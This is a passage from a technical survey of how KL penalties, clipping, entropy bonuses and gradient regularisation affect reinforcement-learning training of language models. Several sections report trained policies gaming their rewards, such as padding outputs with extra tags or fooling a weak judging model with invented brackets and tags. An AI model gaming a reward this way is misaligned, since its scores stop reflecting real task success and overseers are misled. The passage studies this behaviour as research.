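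In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe such a failure in long chains of mathematical reasoning. They attribute it to a badly initialised critic and to this fading of the reward signal. They repair the value function, as the Atari remedies do, by training the critic before reinforcement learning starts and using different values of λ for the critic and the policy.

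Value learning is more attractive for agents that take many steps, because one score at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps mattered. Collecting new attempts can also be slow and expensive, so developers have good reasons to reuse old data. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to operate a phone by learning action values from logged data with temporal-difference learning, using features from a vision-language model that stays frozen during this stage. It then samples several actions from the policy and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest estimated value. This method combines all three ingredients, so the older evidence is directly relevant. However, the policy learns only from actions it already proposes, which limits its exposure to badly overestimated ones.

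There is also a theoretical argument, independent of reward errors, for a penalty towards the starting model in multi-step training. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies problems in which suitably defined values are linear in known features. It finds that the penalty coefficient β plays a similar role to the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. A large gap makes learning easier because small errors in the values don't change which action looks best. A KL penalty has a comparable effect even without a gap. If every value is wrong by at most ε, the odds between two actions change by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.22. Without the penalty, the same error could switch the policy completely from one action to another.

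This result is about how hard the learning problem is, and it wouldn't prevent the divergence in the two-state example. Lowering β to recover the true reward lost to the penalty also weakens the protection. At β = 0.001, the same error of 0.01 could change the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million.

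## Keeping policy updates reliable when the reward is right

GRPO avoids the instabilities of bootstrapping, but it still has to estimate from samples how to change the policy. Like PPO, it is a policy-gradient method, which means it samples responses, makes those that scored above average more likely and makes the rest less likely. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected total reward exceeds the policy's average in the same situation.

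Even with exact advantages, training can fail because an update changes the policy too much, or because the advantages are too small to learn from. Limiting the size of each update guards against the first problem. When training stalls, an entropy bonus sometimes helps, but a KL penalty towards the starting model usually doesn't.

### Why large updates fail

Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, for a reward of 1, or a bridge. Crossing the bridge carefully pays 2 and crossing it carelessly pays −2. The current policy takes the bridge 1% of the time and always crosses carefully, so it earns 1.01 on average. An update now proposes a policy that always takes the bridge and always crosses carelessly. (In a neural network, carelessness could spread from the main road, where it did no harm.)

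The training algorithm can judge this proposal only from the current policy's data. Taking the bridge has an advantage of 2 − 1.01 = 0.99. Careless crossing has an advantage of −4, but the current policy reaches the bridge only 1% of the time, so this subtracts just 0.04. The estimated reward of the new policy is therefore 1.01 + 0.99 − 0.04 = 1.96, while its real reward is −2. The rewards and advantages are all correct, but the estimate is wrong because it weights each situation by how often the current policy reaches it.

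A smaller step avoids the problem. If the robot follows the proposed policy with probability α at each decision and the current policy otherwise, the estimated reward is 1.01 + 0.95α, but the real reward is 1.01 + 0.95α − 3.96α². The real reward peaks at about 1.07 when α is 12% and is back to 1.01 at 24%.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the estimate's error is at most proportional to α² in general, and proposed mixing policies in this way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the proposed policy has an average advantage of 0.1 when values are rescaled to the range of a single reward. The α they recommend is then only 0.025%, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.00125.

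Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. Write J for a policy's expected total reward and L for the estimate made with the old policy's data. Their bound is

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C·KL_max(π_old‖π_new), with C = 4γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state, and KL_max is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. At the old policy the divergence is zero and the right side equals J(π_old). A policy that maximises the right side therefore cannot be worse than the old one.

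At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a change of 0.001 nats subtracts almost 40. Using this coefficient would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises L while capping the average divergence over the states the old policy visits. This gives up the strict guarantee, but in their experiments TRPO still tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari games.

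The reward enters this bound only through the advantages, which the proof assumes to be exact. Policy updates therefore still need a limit when the true reward replaces a proxy.

When a language model answers a single question and the whole response counts as one action, the update cannot change which situations come later. The estimate is then exact for any new policy, given unlimited samples, and C is zero because γ is 0. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models trained on verifiable rewards, such as programmatic checks of mathematical answers, and uses it to justify limiting the divergence between successive policies. With whole responses as actions, the stronger reason for such a limit is that samples are scarce. If each token is an action, the language model has the same problem as the robot, because early tokens determine the context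 for later ones.

A batch contains only responses sampled from the old policy. To evaluate a new policy with it, the algorithm multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. As a rule of thumb, N reweighted samples are about as informative as N/(1 + χ²) fresh ones, where χ² is the divergence that also limits how much a reward model's average error can grow. At a χ² of 99, a batch of 1,000 responses is about as informative as ten fresh ones, even if every response is scored perfectly.

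### PPO's clipped ratio

PPO replaces TRPO's ceiling with a change to the objective. For each sampled action, let ρ be the ratio of its new probability to its old one and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. Here ε is a setting, often 0.2, unrelated to the ε in TRPO's bound. The next table shows the result for an action that had a probability of 10% under the old policy.

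| Advantage | New probability | Ratio ρ | ρ·A | PPO's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 12% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 15% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 8% | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 5% | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 15% | 1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Raising a good action's probability from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further to 15% adds nothing. If an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction, the objective reflects the full error, so later steps can correct it. Clipping removes the incentive to move too far but doesn't prevent it, because other samples change the same parameters and can still push a ratio outside the range.

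*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1.

| Limit on each update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
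| KL penalty towards the old policy, fixed coefficient | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| KL penalty towards the old policy, adjusted coefficient | 0.68 to 0.74 |

The researchers judged the policies on the reward the simulator supplied, so limiting updates cannot have helped by correcting reward errors. This is strong evidence that regularisation can help an imperfect optimiser. The size of the gap is less informative, because a very bad result on one task, a running robot, made the first score negative. The gain came from staying close to the policy that had gathered the latest data. A penalty for leaving the starting policy would have been pointless, because the robots began with random behaviour.

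Jacob Hilton, who worked with Gao on the overoptimisation experiments, argued in 2022 that a well-tuned PPO can work without a KL penalty in the reward, because its local limit already controls how fast the policy changes. He meant training that optimises the policy only a little, where he expected success from any reasonable method that raises reward while controlling change. Gao and colleagues made the same point about PPO's limit. They added that it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

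PPO's limit on each update can replace the KL penalty only in a short run. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If one update moves a policy 0.02 nats and the growth stays quadratic, ten updates move it 2 nats and a hundred move it 200.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor one to train on. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B about half the time each, and a terrible response C once in a billion. One reward model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at −1. Another scores A at 0.99, B at 1 and C at −1. Both rank all three correctly, so the same policy is best under both, but B's lead over A is only a hundredth as large under the second. With the same learning rate, gradient ascent on the second takes a hundred times as long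 to raise B's share to 90%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalise this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. With exact gradients and very small steps, they prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

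The minimum time applies to increasing either the true reward or the proxy. When the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum rises tenfold. In the example above, the second model's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so the minimum rises about 22-fold, and the actual slowdown is larger. The proof rules out a slow start followed by rapid progress by showing that when the variance is low, both the gradient and its rate of change are small.

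Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order. It works because training soon makes that good response common. Training with the same model would be slow if the starting policy hardly ever produced that response.

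A KL penalty does not fix this. The theorem holds for objectives that include one, whatever its coefficient. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and after that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. It also changes where training ends. At β = 0.1, the penalised optimum produces B more than 99.99% of the time for the first reward model, but only 52.5% of the time for the second.

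In this example, multiplying the scores by 100 would fix the speed problem. In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples. Razin and colleagues warn that when the variance is low, this estimate may be mostly noise, which multiplying the scores would also amplify. Rescaling did not change the pattern in their preliminary experiments. They suggest training reward models to score good and bad responses further apart, but leave open how best to do it.

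The main experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters for six passes through a set of prompts, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. It also used five proxies trained on different mixtures of comparisons, and another reward made by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were put on the same overall scale. The next table shows four of these rewards.

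| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, gains in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

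With longer training, the proxies lost their lead because the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while diverging less from the starting policy. A second experiment used public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train language models of up to 3 billion, and the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

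These results show that a good enough reward model must also separate the responses the policy currently writes. If it doesn't, the remedy is to change the shape of the reward.

Verifiable rewards have the same weakness in a more extreme form. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 99.9% of the time. All eight get the same correct score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two actions lead back and one leads forward. A policy that chooses at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

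### What an entropy bonus does for the optimiser

A policy can also stall by committing too early. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, a policy learned to stay in one of two states before it had finished learning what to do in the other. The share of time it spent in the other state fell from 20% to about one part in ten million, and its average reward hardly changed for a very long time.

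Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested whether an entropy bonus stops a policy from settling for a smaller reward. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. The rewards had no errors, and the grid was simple enough to compute the gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise. Gradient ascent ended at the smaller reward from about 25% of random starting points. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none of the runs did.

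Ahmed and colleagues found that the objective was almost flat around the inferior solution, and that the policies between it and the better solution were worse than either. With an entropy bonus, the objective increased in many directions from the inferior solution. More random policies also learned faster in several simulated robot tasks, but the effect varied by task.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that an entropy bonus can speed up convergence. They studied policies that store one adjustable score per action in each state and use the softmax function to exponentiate the scores and rescale them into probabilities. With exact gradients and no bonus, the gap to the best possible reward shrinks like 1/t after t steps, and no analysis can improve on that rate. With a bonus, the policy converges exponentially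 fast to the one that maximises reward plus bonus. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend the exponential rate to some problems with continuous states and actions.

The target with a bonus, however, is the best policy for reward plus entropy. A case with two actions makes the difference clear. Let the better action lead by Δ in reward, let p be its probability, let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds, and let τ be the weight of the bonus. Under gradient ascent with very small steps, z grows at the rate

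2p(1 − p)·(Δ − τz).

Without a bonus, the last factor is always Δ, but p(1 − p) shrinks as the policy improves, so each halving of the remaining error takes about twice as long as the last, which is the 1/t rate. With a bonus, z stops growing at Δ/τ. If Δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the policy quickly settles on choosing the worse action 27% of the time. At τ = 0.01, that share falls to 0.005%, but the final approach to it is more than 40,000 times slower.

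Once the better action is already more likely, z is positive and the bonus only slows progress towards it. The bonus helps when the policy starts out favouring the worse action. Suppose the better action starts with a probability of 0.005%, a log-odds of −10. With Δ and τ both at 0.1, the last factor is 1.1 with the bonus and 0.1 without it, so the policy starts moving towards the better action 11 times as fast. A bonus that fades away after helping the policy out of a bad start, as in the grid experiment, gives this early speed-up without slowing progress later.

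A KL penalty towards the starting policy has the opposite effect here, since it rewards the policy for keeping its initial preference. With β = 0.1, the better action's probability would stop at 0.012%. The penalty includes an entropy bonus, but its other term, which favours responses that are likely under the starting policy, cancels the bonus's benefit.

The benefit of entropy may not carry over to language models. Razin and colleagues note that an entropy bonus often brings no noticeable improvement in language generation, because the number of possible outputs is so large. In theory, natural policy gradient also fixes flat landscapes, but it involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, which means 10^18 entries for a model with a billion parameters.

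### Faster learning of a different goal

Other theorists argue that a KL penalty reduces the amount of data needed to learn. They measure regret, which is how far a learner falls short of the best policy in total over T rounds. In each round the learner gets a prompt, gives a response and observes its true reward with random noise. Without a penalty, regret usually grows like √T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for the KL-penalised problem whose regret grows only like (log T)/β, multiplied by factors for the complexity of the possible reward functions. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

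The improvement comes from the smoothing described in the previous section. When a small error switches an unpenalised policy to another response, the loss is about as large as the error. The penalised objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β·KL(π‖π*), which for small errors is about the variance of the error divided by 2β. At β = 0.1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 lower the objective by about 0.05, while errors of 0.01 lower it by about 0.0005. As data accumulate, the squared error shrinks roughly like 1/t, so the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly like log T.

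This regret compares the learner with the best policy for the penalised objective, which includes the penalty as part of the goal. In the three-response example with the corrected reward, that policy earns a mean true reward of 0.53 out of a possible 1 at β = 1, so a learner with no regret could still get just over half of the available reward.

Lowering β to recover the lost reward removes the penalty's advantage in sample efficiency. To come within ε of the best penalised score, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² for ordinary learning. If the reference policy gives the best response a probability of q, the penalty reduces true reward by at most β·log(1/q). Keeping that loss below ε requires β to be about ε/log(1/q), which makes the number of samples proportional to log(1/q)/ε², the ordinary rate again. The theory is therefore good evidence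 for a KL penalty only if closeness to the reference is valuable for its own sake, or if a moderate loss of reward is acceptable.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that the learner can represent the true reward function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. If the best available reward function is wrong by up to ζ on some response, the paper's regret bound over T rounds gains a term proportional to Tζ²/β. Leaving out constants, at β = 0.1 an error of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the bound every round, and an error of 0.01 adds 0.001. For tasks with H steps, the extra term also grows with H³. Neither more data nor the penalty removes this term, but a better class of reward models can. The bound gets worse as β falls. Hong and colleagues also measure regret against the penalised optimum.

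### Old samples and mismatched software

In large-scale training, the policy that generates the responses often differs slightly from the one being updated. Long responses are slow to generate, so developers may keep using samples from weights that are several updates old. Many also generate with one program and train with another. The two round numbers differently, so identical weights can give slightly different probabilities. In both cases the data are off-policy, even if every response gets the right score.

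*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states the trust-region bound using separate symbols for the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained. The distance that has to stay small is the one between these two policies. If this divergence grows with the square of the number of updates, samples ten updates old come from a policy about a hundred times as far away, in nats, as samples one update old.

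Rounding errors are tiny for each token but add up over long responses. Suppose they change each token's log-probability by independent, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of 2, so the probability ratio for the whole response is typically wrong by a factor of about seven. Reweighting the responses to correct for this makes 1,000 samples only about as informative as 18 fresh ones. Without the correction, the estimate is less noisy but biased. Clipping each token's ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 would have almost no effect, because nearly every ratio already lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

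This arithmetic explains how mismatch could destabilise training, but not how much of the instability in real runs it causes. Developers can test that by repeating an unstable run with the same reward, but with either fresh samples or two programs that compute identical probabilities. If the repeated run is stable, the reward did not cause the instability.

Late in training, the policy may be 50 nats from the starting model but only a small fraction of a nat from the policy that generated the latest batch. A KL penalty towards the starting model would undo some of what the policy has learned without making the update from that batch more reliable.

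## What happened when the KL penalty was removed

A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem gives a far more accurate reward than a model of human preferences. If the KL penalty towards the starting model mostly makes up for reward errors, developers who train on such checks should be able to drop it. Many did so from early 2025, and their models still learned well. But they kept other limits on the policy, and a few runs with programmatic rewards became unstable without the penalty.

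### Recipes without the penalty

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, whose objective includes a KL penalty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the penalty out in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training was stable without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Their largest model was trained for a tenth as many steps as one that DeepSeek had trained from the same base model, and beat it on three benchmarks.

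*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so there is no need to hold it back. This argument concerns the penalty's drawbacks. Lambert gives an argument based on reward quality, that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models.

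Both recipes kept other controls, as the next table shows.

| Setting | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Policy updates per batch | 1 | 16 |
| Clipping range for probability ratios | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| Learning rate | One millionth | One millionth |
| Value function | Learns from final rewards, without bootstrapping | None |
| Precaution against checking errors | Leaves out multiple-choice and proof problems | Rewrites problems to have integer answers |

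With one update per batch, the samples always come from the current policy. The ratio that PPO clips is then 1, so clipping has no effect, and the small learning rate and fresh samples keep policy changes small, as a trust region would. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, so it needs clipping. It raises the upper limit because responses had become nearly identical in early runs, and the usual limit removes any incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one batch. Both recipes therefore stopped keeping the policy close to the starting model but still limited the size of each step.

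The results don't measure the effect of removing the penalty. A first run with ordinary GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Five changes, which did not include removing the KL penalty, raised this to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's model. One of the five corrected the reward, which had penalised answers cut off at a length limit even when their reasoning was sound. Ignoring these answers raised the score from 30% to 36% and made training much more stable, so some of the instability had come from reward errors.

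A three-point lead is also small for this benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published models under matched conditions, and two models' scores on the same competition changed by 6 and 8 points.

Even with a correct reward, GRPO has a flaw that a KL penalty doesn't address. It averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that this bias can make wrong answers progressively longer, and corrects it with a modified algorithm called Dr. GRPO, in a recipe that also drops the KL penalty.

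Later developers followed these examples. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, copies *DAPO*'s decision to drop the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the large open models trained without it. Lambert describes a run in which an earlier Olmo model trained for about a million episodes with β = 0. Its reward climbed while its divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, so divergence doesn't necessarily keep growing when nothing penalises it.

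### Recipes that kept it, and what replaced it

Some developers kept the penalty. ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, combines it with periodic resets of the reference policy. According to Tu and colleagues, its developers report that the trained model finds solutions the base model doesn't reach however often it is sampled, especially on problems where the base model was weak. This fits the earlier point that a moving reference doesn't limit how far a policy can eventually move from its starting point.

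Accounts conflict on whether Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues write that its developers kept the penalty for stability, but Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no penalty and no reference policy. Both could be right if K2's penalty measured distance from a recent policy instead of the starting one.

The accuracy of the reward doesn't always determine whether researchers use a KL penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes one in its experiments on verifiable problems and omits it from its main experiments on problems without verifiable answers, which is the opposite of what the reward-error account would suggest.

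GLM-5's 2026 recipe for tool-using agents drops the KL penalty to speed up learning, according to Lambert. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient β to zero.

In TMax, instability grew when tasks took more than ten turns and was absent when they took fewer than five. Lambert and his colleagues blame drift between the policy that generates the samples and the one being trained. DPPO, one of the newer methods that target this drift directly, ignores a token in the update if the two policies give it very different probabilities. It measures the gap by the difference between the probabilities, while PPO uses their ratio. A token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03% has a ratio of 3, although the policy has hardly changed. A token whose probability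 falls from 90% to 75% has a ratio of 0.83, which PPO's usual range allows despite the drop of 15 percentage points.

### Experiments that changed only the penalty

A few studies changed β and left the rest of the recipe alone. Their results point in different directions.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to training collapse, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented it. At that setting, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty on 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty can hardly have prevented changes that raised reward. It could only have countered changes that didn't, such as drift from noisy updates. This is good evidence for the optimisation account, but it comes from one task, which the researchers suspect was unusual.

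Their reward also had errors, which such a weak penalty couldn't have fixed. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and went straight to the answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes padded its responses with extra tags.

In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.04, responses suddenly became long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps before returning to normal. With β = 0.001, training was much steadier, and the final model scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four measures. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trains models to translate, found that responses grew longer without the penalty, while translation quality improved by about the same amount.

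A very small penalty can therefore prevent a collapse in one setting, while training can be unstable with a larger one in another. Each study used only one reward design, so neither result shows how the value of the penalty depends on the reward.

### Changing the reward and the penalty together

Ackermann and colleagues varied both. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was based on a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was a score from a judging model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. Both rewards also included points for formatting.

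They used each reward with no penalty, with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, or with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply if the model's parameters changed slightly. The next table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
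| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The results followed the pattern that the reward-error account predicts. When the rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When the judge supplied the reward, the penalty raised the smaller model's score by 3.5 points and kept the larger model from collapsing. Policies trained without a penalty had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags.

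Improving the reward also raised accuracy more than adding a KL penalty did. For the larger model without a penalty, replacing the judge with the rule raised accuracy by 71 points. Keeping the judge and adding a penalty gave about three quarters of that gain. For the smaller model, the penalty gave only about a ninth of the gain from replacing the judge.

Under the rule, the penalty probably lowered the score by 8 points because it slowed learning, not because it made the optimum worse. A correct answer earned 2 reward points, so at β = 0.05 the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer over a wrong one in the same format by e^40. That policy would get nearly every problem right, as long as the starting model solved it occasionally. The researchers took β from their experiments on human-style preferences without tuning it, so a weaker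 penalty might not have lowered the score at all.

They did tune the penalties in those preference experiments, which used the AlpacaFarm instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the comparisons for training a reward model and later judged the policies. The next table shows how often it preferred a policy's response to a reference response.

| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | KL with reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
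|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

With a learned reward, the KL penalty helped at every size. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate on training prompts, so the penalty must have had a benefit beyond that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues had found no such benefit in their PPO experiment. The two studies used different algorithms and models, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

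### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy, after which training continues with the same β. If the reward is fixed and each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after k stages is

π_k ∝ π_ref·exp(k·r/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. This is also the solution of a single stage with a penalty of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one stage at β = 0.06.

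Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores. The proxy rewards ended up about equal, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched it, and neither did a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β at each stage.

The gold model preferred a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78% of the time with resets. Two of the other three models gained 8 and 16 percentage points with resets, and the third lost half a point.

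The two methods have the same optimum under the same faulty reward model, so the difference must have come from the path training took. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses rose. Training seems to have moved among policies with nearly equal proxy rewards and settled on ones whose responses the reward model scored more accurately.

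This fits neither account neatly, because the errors were in the reward model but the harm they did depended on how the optimiser approached the solution. Working out which policy a regulariser makes optimal is therefore not enough to judge it.

### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation tries to get the same benefit without a reference policy. It maximises

J − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to change the update so that the gradient shrinks. This added about 90 milliseconds to each update in one setup, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

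The gradient of J is zero at a peak, so the gradient regularisation term is zero there too. A policy at the highest peak therefore remains optimal, which is usually not true under a KL penalty. In principle, gradient regularisation affects only which peak the optimiser finds and how it gets there.

Noisy updates keep a policy moving around a peak instead of settling on it. Suppose J falls by c·x²/2 at a distance x from the peak, so the squared gradient is c²x². At x = 0.1, the squared gradient is 1 for a sharp peak with c = 10 but only 0.01 for a flat one with c = 1. The extra term therefore penalises the policy much more near a sharp peak than near a flat one.

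Why should flat peaks be more trustworthy? Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes slowly between similar responses. A proxy whose score jumps between two such responses must then be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that for a fraction P of response pairs, the responses are similar but their proxy scores differ by more than K, and that the true rewards of similar responses differ by at most D, which is less than K. The reward model's average loss on comparisons then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

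2·(σ(K) − σ(D))²·P,

where σ is the function that turns score differences into preference probabilities. With K = 2 and D = 0.2, this is 0.22 × P. The researchers connect sharp peaks to such pairs with a further proof, which covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Language models choose separate tokens, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works for them.

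The method's results with the rule-based reward support the optimisation account. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller model and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger one. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without it. A policy that always gives the right answer in the right format earns the most reward with or without the extra term. The gains must therefore come from finding a better policy under the same reward, unless they are due to chance.

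But this reward measured formatting as well as accuracy. On GSM8K, a response could earn up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness. Training without regularisation concentrated on the formatting points, which were easier to earn. Regularisation made formatting slightly worse, but answers were more often correct. The problem could be described as bad weights in the reward or as an optimiser that learned the easy part first. The best policy is the same either way, so it is an optimisation problem by the definition of reward misspecification used here, but a reward with better weights might also have solved it.

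In the MATH runs, accuracy without regularisation also fell on the hardest fifth of problems, from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth. With gradient regularisation, it rose on both, from 15.4% to 16.2% on the hardest fifth and from 87.9% to 89.2% on the easiest. These changes are only about a point each, so they are much weaker evidence than the collapse under the judge.

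Tuning may also have favoured the new method. It used a larger learning rate than the other runs, although the researchers tried both rates for the unregularised runs. They repeated the GSM8K experiments three times at 0.5 billion parameters, but reported no measure of variation for the results at 1.5 billion.

Gradient regularisation can also partly make up for a weaker reward model. A policy trained with it under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was as accurate as one trained without it under a 4-billion-parameter judge, and training took about the same time. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, its advantage over the other penalties was clearest when the reward model was weak. With the strongest of the three reward models, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

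Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong, and could cause reward hacking there. They also concede that the assumption that the true reward changes slowly is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer incorrect.

Their policies had at most 3 billion parameters, while Hu and colleagues and *DAPO* trained models with 32 billion. Larger models may be less easily damaged by a bad update, or better at finding a judge's mistakes. The small models also trained for at most about 1,500 updates, so the results don't show whether a penalty becomes more useful in longer runs such as ProRL's.

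### Errors in programmatic checks

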